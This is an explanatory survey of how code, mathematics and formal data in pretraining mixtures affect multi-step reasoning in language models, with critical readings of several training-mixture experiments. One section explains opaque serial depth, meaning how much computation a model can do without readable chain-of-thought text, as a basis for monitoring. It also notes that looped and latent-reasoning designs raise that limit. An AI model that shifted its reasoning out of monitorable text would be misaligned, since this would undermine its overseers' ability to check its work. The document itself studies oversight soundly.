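# How code, mathematics and formal data in pretraining affect multi-step reasoning and internal planning in language models

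## Training mixtures, hidden computation and three meanings of long horizon

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities depend heavily on its training text, and developers now make source code and mathematics a large part of that text. They do this partly because programming is among the main uses of these models, and partly because they believe that programs and proofs, in which each line depends on earlier lines, teach a model to reason through many steps on any subject. This belief also matters for safety. If the choice of training text changes how far ahead a model can plan, and especially how much it can work out without writing anything down, developers might use that choice to limit the ability, or at least to document it.

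### Prediction and the stages of training

Models handle text as tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks and symbols, from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model gives every entry a probability of being the next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights so that the token that really follows becomes more probable. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, write the quantity to minimise, averaged over the training text, as

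−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. A probability of one half for the correct token adds 0.69 to this loss; a probability of 1% adds 4.6. The formula contains no term for reasoning. But suppose a program sets a variable to 17 + 26 and a comment further down gives the value. The only dependable way to predict the comment is to do the sum, so training favours weights that do it. That is the simplest argument for expecting code to teach more than programming.

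The shorter stages that follow begin with mid-training and cooldown, late phases of pretraining that give more weight to selected, high-quality data. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Code and mathematics appear in all of these stages, so it is hard to attribute a finished model's abilities to its pretraining text.

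### What counts as code, and how much of it models receive

Two experiments on "code" can test quite different material, because papers define the term differently. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) count only standalone executable programs as "code". These come mostly from GitHub, and code must still make up more than 60% of each file after comments and boilerplate are removed. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other mixtures of code and explanation go in a separate class, while the mathematics class includes formal expressions, proofs, derivations and problems with solutions. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used GitHub files with the comments left in, and suspected that pairing programs with plain-language descriptions might affect the results.

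Formal data is a wider class that covers any text that follows exact rules, including programs, proofs and artificial sequences with no subject matter. For example, Yamaguchi and colleagues briefly train models on a language of interleaved brackets, such as ( [ ( ] ) ), before ordinary pretraining.

Zhao and colleagues put the usual share of code in general-purpose models at roughly 10% to 30% of the pretraining text. Few leading developers publish their figures, so the documented cases come mainly from open models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an early large example, with 17% code in a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues tabulate three open mixtures, SmolLM3, OLMo3 and Marin, counting only the long first stage of each. In the summer of 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* documented a German–English model,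 and *A.X K2 Technical Report* documented one whose main languages are English and Korean. Of these models, Beam has the highest share of code. It is an open-weight model for coding and agent work that the company Reflection described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026.

| Model | Code | Mathematics, or the nearest category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17% | 25% (mathematical and reasoning text) | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
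| SmolLM3, first stage | 12.0% | 3.0% | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| OLMo3, first stage | 7.1% | 3.4% | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| Marin, first phase | 6.1% | 1.3% | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
| German–English model, first phase | about 15% | about 6% | *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* |
| A.X K2, first stage | 8.56% | no comparable figure | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
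| Beam | 35.47% | 23.87% (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

These rows are not exactly comparable. OLMo3's natural-language share includes academic papers, which make up 12.6% of the whole mixture, so the model's training data is more technical than its row suggests. In the second training stage of A.X K2, code is 7.35% of the mixture when the developers sort text by language and 18.83% when they sort it by source and purpose, presumably because much writing about code is in English or Korean. The shares also include repeated data. Beam's 8.4 trillion code tokens come from 3.6 trillion distinct ones, each used 2.3 times on average. Even so, the difference between the extremes is too large to be an artefact of labelling, since Beam was trained on about three times as many code tokens as Llama 3.

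### How many steps fit between two tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers (52 in Beam), and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. In a typical layer, an attention step mixes in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state to compute probabilities for the next token, and the system picks a token based on them. A single pass through the stack is called a forward pass.

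Attention carries information forwards along the text and upwards through the layers, never back down. A value that first appears at layer 30 can influence later tokens only from layer 31 on. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel computation but hardly lengthens the longest chain of dependent operations. To get more sequential steps, an ordinary transformer has to write a token, which then passes through all the layers in the next forward pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use this fact to argue for monitoring the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, because work that needs a long enough sequence of steps must pass through text that people can read.

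Suppose a prompt defines a = 3, b = a + 4, c = 2 × b and d = c − 5, then asks for d. A model that reasons in writing can produce "a is 3, so b is 7, so c is 14, so d is 9". Each forward pass then needs one lookup and one small calculation, and later passes can use the results already in the text. If the model has to answer immediately, the next token must be 9, so the hidden states have to carry the intermediate values, with one layer producing the 7, a later layer the 14 and a still later layer the 9. The model can do part of this work while it processes the definitions, because the hidden states at "b = a + 4" can already hold the 7. If the definitions are in reverse order, it cannot calculate any of these values until it reaches a = 3 at the end, because no token has access to what comes after it. A modern model has enough layers for four steps, but it would not have enough for four hundred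 unless it had learned a shortcut that combines several steps in parallel.

Models can do some computation of this kind without writing out the steps. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), models trained on programs only as source code, without sample inputs and outputs, could sometimes give a program's output directly. They were more reliable when they stepped through the program in writing.

Layer counts are a rough measure of the limit, because designs differ in what a layer contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, along the longest path that does not pass through readable text. They call this length opaque serial depth. Adding up n numbers takes only about log₂ n rounds, because the additions can proceed in pairs, so wide layers and long prompts cost little depth. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models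 run from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of elementary operations and give an approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 50 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and 131,072 tokens of text, the result is 50 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,100. Doubling the text length adds 50 to this result, while doubling the number of layers adds 4,100. A single lookup takes many elementary operations, so none of these figures is a count of reasoning steps.

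Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that limited depth restricts planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely held conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve a standard planning problem in which the goal is to choose the best actions in an environment with known rules and chance events. This result concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without bound, so a model with fifty or a hundred layers could still do a good deal of modest planning within those layers.

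The training mixture does not change the limit itself. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure so that developers can calculate it from the architecture and training recipe before training starts, and they point out that training a model to compress several written steps into one forward pass leaves its depth unchanged. The data might, however, change how much of the available depth a model uses for chained steps.

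Some newer designs raise the limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and a latent-reasoning model feeds hidden states back into its first layer without turning them into words. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that OpenAI had limited how far it uses the method. He has also said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which would be a large jump by past standards. Among open models, they found that depth had grown only slowly in recent years and that no model with written reasoning had a depth above 17,000.

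### Three meanings of "long horizon"

Researchers use "long horizon" for at least three abilities, and much of the confusion about the effects of code comes from failing to distinguish them. It can mean long written reasoning, such as a chain of thought that stays coherent for thousands of tokens. It can mean computing many dependent steps, or planning far ahead, within the hidden states, as when a model chooses a rhyme before it starts the line. Or it can mean long tasks that an agent carries out with tools, such as repairing a large program over several hours.

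Any one of these can grow without the others. Sheffield and colleagues observe that developers have increased sequential computation mainly by having models write more, while opaque depth has barely changed. By their measure, an agent that works for a day and keeps its notes in plain text has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass. Planning the rhyme requires look-ahead in the hidden states, even though the whole output may be a dozen words. These differences matter a lot for oversight, because a monitor can read a chain of thought and an agent's notes, but researchers need specialised experiments to learn what hidden states contain.

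The three abilities may also come from different sources. After a code-heavy pretraining run, Reflection trained Beam for work as an agent by adding data on software engineering and command-line terminal use in mid-training, then running four weeks of reinforcement learning with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Beam's scores were still rising when that run ended. It is impossible to tell from such a model how much of its persistence on long tasks came from the 35% of code in the first stage.

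Most studies of training mixtures do not directly measure long-horizon ability in any of the three senses. Petty and colleagues tested whether models could recombine familiar words and grammatical structures in new ways, and gave them the short questions of BigBench, a collection of 204 tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues used ten benchmarks of reading comprehension, science questions, common sense and word prediction. Zhao and colleagues included competition mathematics, which comes closest to long written reasoning, but a score for correct answers does not show how many steps the model took or where it took them. Reflection chose its mixture chiefly by prediction loss. It accepted a change only if the model reached the same loss with clearly less computation and did no worse on other tests. A gain on any of these measures could come from better multi-step reasoning, but also from more knowledge,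 tidier output or greater familiarity with the question format.

### Where the belief came from

The idea spread widely through a blog post by Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), published that December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They were trying to trace the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, including chain-of-thought reasoning, to their sources. By their account, the original GPT-3 had no training on code and could not do chain-of-thought reasoning. A later version with instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers) did it badly, and the next generation, trained on both code and text, did it well. Instruction tuning alone therefore seemed an unlikely cause, and they named code the "number one suspect". They added that Google's PaLM, which had a small share of code in its training data, could also reason in this way, and that writing a procedure resembles solving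 a problem step by step. They also cited Peter Liu of Google Brain, who suggested that the next word of ordinary prose usually depends on the words just before it, while code often requires a model to close a bracket opened much earlier or use a definition given there.

OpenAI had not published the training data of the models Fu and colleagues compared, and code was not the only thing that had changed. Fu and colleagues themselves thought it highly likely that the stronger models did not descend from the original GPT-3, since their training data ran to 2021 and they could take in texts four times as long. They wrote that they had correlations but no hard evidence of cause. Interconnects' *Code* called the evidence circumstantial, and Petty and colleagues later described the claim as speculation. Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could keep track of what happens to objects in a text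 while GPT-3 apparently could not, and they also suspected code was the reason. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities* (2024) grants that the cause was unclear because the training data was undisclosed.

Comparing open models avoids the secrecy but does not fully isolate the effect of code. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so the two differ in the total amount of training as well as in its content. Comparing one such pair also cannot show what happens as the share of code rises gradually. Petty and colleagues therefore trained same-sized models from scratch on mixtures ranging from no code to 90% code.

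## How much code in the mixture helps, and on what tasks

A developer can raise the share of code in a corpus by replacing other text with code or by adding code and making the corpus larger. Both methods can reach the same percentage, but the resulting models are trained on different amounts of natural language and for different lengths of time. Some of the disagreement about whether code helps reasoning comes from this difference, and more comes from the choice of tests.

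### Replacing text and adding to it

In a substitution experiment the total number of tokens stays fixed, so every token of code takes the place of a token of natural language. In an addition experiment the natural language stays fixed and the code comes on top. Petty and colleagues ran both, under the names "competitive" and "additive". If m is the share of code, their substitution mixtures follow

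code tokens = m × total tokens
language tokens = (1 − m) × total tokens

with the same total every time. In the addition mixtures the number of language tokens is the constant, which gives

total tokens = language tokens / (1 − m)

Both series start from 132 billion tokens of web text. At 25% code, substitution replaces 33 billion of those tokens with code, leaving 99 billion tokens of language. Addition keeps all 132 billion and adds 44 billion tokens of code, for a total of 176 billion. Petty and colleagues stopped addition at 50% code, where the corpus is twice its original size, because the total grows without limit as the share of code approaches 100%. They took substitution up to 90% code, which leaves only 13.2 billion tokens of language.

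Neither design completely isolates the effect of code. A substitution model may do worse on general knowledge simply because it saw less language data, and an addition model may do better because it trained on more tokens, a third more at 25% code. Petty and colleagues therefore trained a language-only control for each addition mixture. For example, the control for the model trained on 132 billion tokens of language and 44 billion of code was trained on 176 billion tokens of language. Comparing the two shows whether a developer training on another 44 billion tokens should use code or more language.

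### An early comparison with unequal training

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, tested the effect of adding code without such a control. They took two existing Chinese models from the PanGu family, one with 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and one with 13 billion, and trained a 2.6-billion-parameter counterpart, CodePanGu, on about 100 gigabytes of similar text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python.

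CodePanGu scored higher than the text model of the same size on every reasoning test. On analogy questions from the Chinese civil service examination it scored 36.12% against 32.24%, slightly above even the 13-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller on legal questions (28.70% against 27.00%) and science questions (46.06% against 45.93%). On logic it scored 40.90% against 36.36%, but every logic score in the paper is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and the two models differed by one answer. Despite being five times the size of the small text model, the 13-billion-parameter model did no better on the legal questions and slightly worse on the science questions, so these two tests are poorly suited to detecting an effect of code.

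Ma and colleagues also tested chain of thought on the analogies, supplying the worked reasoning in the prompt. CodePanGu reached 72.84% and the text model 69.55%. Because the models only had to draw an answer from the reasoning they were given, the result is no evidence that training on code taught CodePanGu to produce such reasoning itself.

The larger problem is that CodePanGu was trained on more data. Petty and colleagues point out that the text model of the same size had about 26.5 billion training tokens and CodePanGu about 42 billion, 58% more. The two models also differ in their vocabularies (40,000 entries against 130,044), number of attention heads and some optimiser settings. Longer training alone might explain gains of this size, but it is less likely to explain CodePanGu's losses. The largest loss was on a reading test that asks for the exact passage answering a question, where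 CodePanGu scored 8.73 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers and the text model scored 15.29. CodePanGu's lead on the analogies also disappeared after Ma and colleagues fine-tuned both small models on instructions that included code.

### The 25% result

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at Cohere controlled for the amount of data by substituting code for text. They trained 64 models of 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. To find the best share of code, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% code.

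The model trained on 25% code had the highest average score across eleven benchmarks that the paper groups as natural language reasoning. It scored 3.4% above the model trained only on text. Reasoning scores stayed high up to 75% code and then fell steeply, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the one trained only on text. Factual recall fell as soon as code was added, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%. Programming scores rose linearly with the share of code and were highest at 100%.

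All of these percentages are relative to another model's score, so they look larger than the gains in points. A text-only model of the same size, trained for twice as long, scored 49.0 out of 100 on the reasoning suite, and a 3.4% gain at that level is about 1.7 points. Aryabumi and colleagues also trained no models with between 0% and 25% code, or between 25% and 50%, so a model with 10% or 40% code might have done better still.

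The paper's best-known figure, an 8.2% gain in reasoning, comes from a different comparison, between two models trained on 400 billion tokens each. One trained only on text. The other trained on an equal mixture of code and text for the first 200 billion tokens and on text with 10% code for the rest, so 30% of its tokens were code. The text-only model scored 49.0 and the other scored 53.0, a relative gain of 8.2%.

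It is unclear how much of that would reappear in a second run, because the paper gives one score per recipe and no spread across random seeds (the arbitrary starting points of a training run). Judging by the paper's own numbers, scores seem to vary a good deal. The half-code model scored 52.0 after 200 billion tokens, while a model that continued on half code to 400 billion scored 51.8. If that 52.0 also describes the 50% model in the test of shares, the 25% model must have scored at least as much, and the model without code at least 50.3. Yet a text-only model trained for twice as long scored 49.0. Unless the two experiments averaged different benchmarks, the text-only score that makes the 8.2% look large was unusually low.

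### What remains after a cooldown

Commercial models go through a cooldown before release, so the comparison after cooldown matters most to developers. In this stage, Aryabumi and colleagues trained each model on another 40 billion tokens of selected text, mathematics, instruction-style data and code, of which 8 billion were code. The scores are averages on the reasoning suite for the 470-million-parameter models.

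| First 400 billion tokens | Before cooldown | After cooldown with code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 | +5.1 |
| Half code throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 | +1.4 |
| Half code, then text with 10% code | 53.0 | 54.9 | +1.9 |
| All code, then text with 10% code | 53.3 | 52.1 | −1.2 |

The best recipe's lead over text-only training shrank from 4.0 points to 0.8. The other two recipes finished behind the text-only model, even though code made up less than 2% of that model's total training tokens. On factual recall, the text-only model scored slightly higher than the best recipe, 11.1 against 10.9.

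A gap of 0.8 points could come from very few answers. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of CommitmentBank, one of the eleven benchmarks, that has 56 test questions. Five more correct answers on a test of that length would raise the eleven-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

The best recipe kept a small advantage in open-ended writing. Another language model compared its answers to 200 prompts with those of the text-only model, and rated the recipe's answers better in 37.7% of cases and the text-only model's better in 33.7%, a net lead of eight prompts.

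There is some evidence that the code in the cooldown was responsible for part of the improvement. When Aryabumi and colleagues gave the 53.0-point model a cooldown without code, its reasoning and programming scores did not improve, whereas a cooldown with code raised its reasoning score to 54.9. But that model had already trained on 120 billion tokens of code in the main run. The text-only model's 5.1-point gain might be due as much to the instruction-style data or the mathematics as to the code, since it had not seen those in any concentration before either. Either way, 40 billion well-chosen tokens at the end of training raised the text-only model's reasoning score by more than the 4.0 points that had separated it from the 53.0-point model.

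### Better code, and easy questions

The kind of code also made a difference. Aryabumi and colleagues used a model trained only on code from the web as a baseline, then replaced part of the data while keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. Replacing 20% with markup such as web pages and documentation files raised the reasoning average by 2.8%. Replacing 15% with discussion threads, bug reports and notebooks raised it by 6.3%. Both changes lowered programming scores. Replacing 10% with formally verified synthetic Python problems raised reasoning by 9% and programming by 44.9%. The synthetic set held only 3.2 billion tokens, so the model must have trained on it about six times.

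A model trained only on code has a lot of room to improve at English, which inflates these gains. Adding the synthetic problems to the best mixed recipe improved reasoning by a relative 2% or so, roughly one point. The dataset is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check whether the benefit came from the programs or from the problem descriptions around them.

For multi-step reasoning, the bigger limitation is that a model can score well on every task in the suite without carrying an intermediate result from one step to the next. The suite contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, school science questions, pronouns to resolve, and stories that need the likelier of two or more endings. Most such questions need one inference and some knowledge of the world. The models answered without worked examples.

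Aryabumi and colleagues ran one test that requires several steps, GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. A model trained with no code at any stage scored 2.9%, and the best model, trained with code at every stage, scored 4.12%. This is a relative gain of 42%, the largest for anything except programming, but an absolute gain of about 1.2 percentage points. Small models solve very few of these problems, and the result is about equally consistent with better multi-step arithmetic and with being slightly better at producing answers in the expected form.

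### Gains in formal notation and arithmetic

Petty and colleagues chose tests closer to the structure of code. For each mixture, they trained five models with 374 million parameters, each from a different random seed. One group of tests measured compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In one of these tests, COGS, the model translates an English sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that identifies the event, the eater and the thing eaten. A variant called COGS-vf uses a simpler notation.

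The test sentences contain combinations that never occur in the fine-tuning examples. In the lexical cases, a familiar word takes a new role, such as "hedgehog" appearing as a subject when it was previously only an object. In the structural cases, which are much harder, a whole phrase appears in a new place. For example, "on the mat" describes the subject of the sentence, although such phrases described only objects in the fine-tuning examples. In a third test, English Passivization, the output is ordinary English, and the model has to turn an active sentence into a passive one.

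For each task, Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. The table gives each line's slope as the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a rise from 0% to 100% code. These figures are extrapolated, not observed gains, because the substitution mixtures stop at 90% code and the addition mixtures at 50%. The control models in the last column had no code, only the same growth in total training.

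| Task | Substitution | Addition | Language-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, structural | +14.7 | +16.5 | −4.8 |
| COGS, structural | +0.9 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| COGS, lexical | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| English Passivization | −41.6 | −26.3 | −19.3 |
| Arithmetic, one digit | +6.2 | +17.2 | not listed |
| Arithmetic, five digits | +12.1 | +39.7 | not listed |
| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 | not listed |
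| Common word parts | −9.3 | −4.9 | not listed |

The first row is the best evidence in this group that code teaches something transferable. At 50% code in the addition series, the fitted lines give about 24.5% accuracy for the model with code and 14.6% for the control, which had the same number of tokens but extra prose instead of code. The extra prose did not improve accuracy. On lexical COGS, the slope was 3.0 points with code and 2.4 with extra prose, so without the control, most of that gain would be wrongly attributed to code.

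Petty and colleagues found evidence that code did more than teach the models to write well-formed formulas. They checked whether the brackets in each output balanced, and found that this hardly improved with more code and sometimes got worse. They concluded that the models had become better at working out which word fills which role. Balanced brackets are a crude measure of good form, so the check doesn't rule out that code improved form in other ways. The effect is also narrow, since structural accuracy on the original COGS notation stayed close to zero at every share of code.

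Arithmetic also improved, and it improved more for longer numbers. Varying the length of the numbers is the closest these experiments come to varying the number of steps in a problem. In the substitution series, the slope rose from 6.2 points for one-digit problems to 13.5 for four digits, then dipped to 12.1 for five. Accuracy in that series peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. The slopes are steeper in the addition series, partly because it stops at 50% code, before any decline, and perhaps partly because its models trained for longer.

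The questions were multiple-choice, though, and some were easy to answer without doing the sum. One asks for 68,824 times 42,716 and offers seven answers, including "banana" and "house". Rounding to 70,000 times 43,000 gives about 3 billion, and only the correct answer, 2,939,885,984, is close to that. A model that got better at estimating products would therefore score higher even if it got no better at calculating them exactly. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) provides separate evidence of a link between code and mathematics. It removed one dataset at a time and measured the change in prediction loss on code, mathematics and general knowledge. The code dataset helped with mathematics more than the mathematics dataset helped with code, although loss on mathematical text is again an indirect measure of reasoning.

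### Losses, and the average over many tasks

Code made the models worse at tasks that depend on English or on facts. The steepest decline was in English Passivization, which tests recombination as COGS does but requires a sentence instead of a formula. The benefit appeared where the answer resembled code, so code did not give these models a general ability to combine familiar parts. Code cannot explain all of the decline in the addition series, because the language-only controls also got worse with longer training.

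General knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, are more informative about the mechanism. Accuracy on them fell in the substitution series, as expected, because those models saw less language. But it fell about as steeply in the addition series, where every model had the same 132 billion tokens of language, so displaced text cannot be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suggest that a lower proportion of language weakens the tendencies that help a model with linguistic tasks, even when the amount of language stays the same. Code and language may also compete for capacity in a small network, which their experiments do not test.

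Any change to a training corpus will help with some tasks and hurt others by chance, so anyone can find examples of either. To check for effects beyond chance, Petty and colleagues fitted the slope of accuracy against code share for every BigBench task that did not involve code, then ran a permutation test. They shuffled the code shares within each task to remove any real connection with accuracy and recomputed the slopes. They then randomly regrouped the real and shuffled slopes 10,000 times and counted how often the differences were as large as those they had observed.

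For multiple-choice tasks in the substitution series, two of five statistics differed significantly between the real and shuffled slopes. The real slopes varied more from task to task (p = 0.0002), and their upper quartile, the level that the best quarter of slopes exceed, was higher (p = 0.006). Both results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five statistics at once. The mean, the skew and the lower quartile showed no significant difference. More code thus made performance more uneven and raised the most favourable slopes, with no clear effect on the average. Petty and colleagues claim in their discussion section that code tends to improve aggregate BigBench performance at a statistically significant level, but the test of the mean does not support that. The version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 has a more careful title,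 framed as a question about how code affects task performance.

### Why there is no single best share

If code helps some tasks and harms others, the best share of code depends on how much weight each task gets. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected the design choices and benchmark scores of 92 open models, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and trained a statistical model to predict the scores from the design choices. Models trained on more code tended to score higher on programming and lower on several language benchmarks, especially above 20% to 25% code. They estimated that the best compromise between programming and language was 15% to 25% code.

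Liu and colleagues present this as a refinement of the 25% estimate, but in Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment 25% was the best share for language reasoning, not counting programming. Liu and colleagues' figure for language tasks alone is about 8%. They tested it by training 460-million-parameter models for 10 billion tokens each, and the results largely agreed. The rest of their evidence is observational, and developers who use a lot of code also differ in other choices. Many also do not publish their full mixtures. Yamaguchi and colleagues list 7.1% code for the first stage of OLMo3, which is close to Liu and colleagues' optimum for language and far below 25%.

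Fan and colleagues compared 25%, 35% and 45% code in models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. Average accuracy on common-sense benchmarks fell steadily as the share of code rose, with a correlation of −0.98 in the larger model. The correlation measures how regular the trend is, not its size, so the loss could still be small. Within these benchmarks, accuracy fell on questions about physical situations but rose on questions about social ones. After fine-tuning, the larger model's science scores rose with the share of code. As code went from 25% to 45%, general web text also fell from 65% to 25%, and curated sources such as Wikipedia rose from 10% to 30%. The common-sense losses may therefore have more to do with the reduction in web text than with the added code.

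These results show fairly clearly that a larger share of code makes a model better at programming and, once the share is high, worse at recalling facts. It can also help a small model compose familiar parts into formal notation, even when compared with a control given equal training. For general reasoning in natural language, the measured benefit of a moderate share is a few points at most, and it is largest in comparisons without a cooldown. At a much larger scale, Zhao and colleagues found that code competed with mathematical reasoning for a fixed budget of tokens.

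These experiments don't establish that the share of code changes how many dependent steps a model can carry out. Among them, only Petty and colleagues' varied the length of the reasoning, by changing the number of digits in arithmetic questions. A percentage also describes a training corpus only roughly. A 10% share of verified programming problems had a larger effect than a 20% share of markup, which suggests that what the code contains, and what surrounds it, may matter more than how much of it there is.

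## Which data carries the benefit: programs, explained code, mathematics or proofs

A corpus labelled "code" usually contains more than programs. The Stack v2, an open collection that developers often train on directly, comes mostly from GitHub. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that it also includes notebooks, documentation, and discussions of bugs and proposed changes. Training on it therefore exposes a model to both programs and a lot of English about what programs do and why they fail. If the model's reasoning scores then rise, the cause could be the programs, the explanations or the pairing of the two.

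Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to separate these causes by pretraining models from scratch. They concluded that bare programs improve programming ability and little else, and that the gains others had credited to code are better explained by texts that lay out their reasoning. Their experiments support the first conclusion better than the second.

### Removing programs but keeping explained code

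Zhao and colleagues collected about 10 trillion tokens and sorted them into seven classes: web text, code, code mixed with natural language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. A function from a repository that computes a loan repayment would go into the code class without its comments. The same function on a web page that derives the formula would go into the mixed class.

They then compared a model trained on all seven classes with one trained without code and one trained without mathematics. This was a substitution experiment, in which every other class grew in proportion to fill the gap. If pᵢ is the original share of a class and c the share of code, the share after removing code is

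pᵢ / (1 − c)

If the data were 20% code and 10% mathematics, for example, removing the code would raise the share of mathematics by a quarter, to 12.5%. The share of the mixed class would grow by the same factor. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding bare programs to training data that already includes explained code, minus any benefit lost from the mathematics they displace.

The main model is a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many small sub-networks (experts). It was probably trained on only a small part of the 10-trillion-token corpus. Training ran for 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, so covering the whole corpus would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens. At a more usual length of 4,096 tokens, the model would have been trained on about 200 billion tokens.

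Removing code made the models much worse at programming but better at mathematics. The model with code scored 14.38% lower on average across the mathematics benchmarks, and the gap seemed to grow with difficulty. Code made almost no difference on the school word problems of GSM8K (+0.4%), but the model with code scored 22.64% lower on the competition problems of MATH and 47.16% lower on the olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench. It also scored a little over 2% lower on each of two common-sense tests.

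Including mathematics in the corpus had mixed effects on programming. Scores were 37.11% higher on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 11.26% higher on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, but 17.30% lower on CruxEval. CruxEval gives the model a short Python function and asks for either its output on a given input or an input that would produce a given output. It is the most relevant of these tests to multi-step reasoning, because following the program line by line is a dependable way to answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that mathematics supplies ideas for designing algorithms but competes with the hybrid reasoning that CruxEval requires.

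### From percentages to points

These figures are all relative changes. On CodeForces, the smaller models in the paper's appendix score between about 1% and 6%. For a model at 5.62%, a relative gain of 37.11% is only about 1.5 percentage points.

The appendix lists absolute scores for four other models but not for the main one, which has 64 experts. Two of the four are mixture-of-experts models with 32 and 16 experts, and two are ordinary transformers with 5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Each cell in the table below gives the score with the data class, then the score without it.

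| Test, and the class removed | 32 experts | 16 experts | 5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, code | 26.4 / 33.6 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 22.8 / 25.6 |
| OlympiadBench, code | 10.2 / 9.3 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 4.2 / 0.6 |
| GSM8K, code | 54.6 / 56.5 | 46.4 / 49.7 | 64.6 / 63.1 | 27.0 / 29.6 |
| CodeForces, mathematics | 5.6 / 3.9 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 5.9 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
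| CruxEval, mathematics | 24.8 / 21.1 | 19.1 / 14.3 | 35.9 / 34.9 | 13.4 / 11.9 |

All four models did worse on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems from MATH, when code was in the mixture, by 2.8 to 7.4 points. With 500 questions, the choice of questions alone gives such a gap a standard error of roughly 3 points, so it is unlikely to explain the two largest gaps.

The results on OlympiadBench and CruxEval, however, are the opposite of the main result. All four models scored higher with code on OlympiadBench and with mathematics on CruxEval. On CodeForces, one model gained from mathematics, one lost, and two stayed at 1.17%, which appears so often in the table that it is probably the lowest possible score. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as consistent with the main ones.

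Another reason for caution is that the paper reports no error bars or repeat runs with different random seeds. Its appendix table also contains evident mistakes. One model scores 20.23% on PIQA, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. The programming averages for the 32-expert and 16-expert models are identical to two decimal places, although their individual scores differ.

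All four models have a lower average score on mathematics tests when trained with code, by 1.3 to 2.3 points in three of them. For the smallest model, the table lists a gap of 5.0 points, but the individual scores differ by only 1.2 points on average. Training with code therefore probably lowers MATH scores by a few points, but the evidence that bare programs do more harm on harder mathematics comes mainly from a single model.

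### Mathematics that looks like code

Zhao and colleagues then looked for data that would help with hard mathematics. They suspected that the useful feature was visible structure, meaning explicit subgoals, separate cases, derivations and checks. They call mathematics texts with this structure "cognitive scaffolds" and found them indirectly.

They began by training a small text classifier to tell code from prose. It learned from 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of web text, from which they had removed anything with code-like indentation, brackets or keywords. They then ran the classifier over their mathematics corpus. A text x counted as a scaffold if

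f(x) ≥ τ

where f(x) is the classifier's score and τ is a threshold that they set high enough to make false positives rare. Finally, they put the selected texts in place of other mathematics and left the total share of mathematics unchanged. The classifier never learned to recognise a good derivation. It learned to recognise code, and so it picked out the mathematics that most resembles code. Its precision of 99.98% refers to telling code from prose, which is much easier than recognising sound reasoning.

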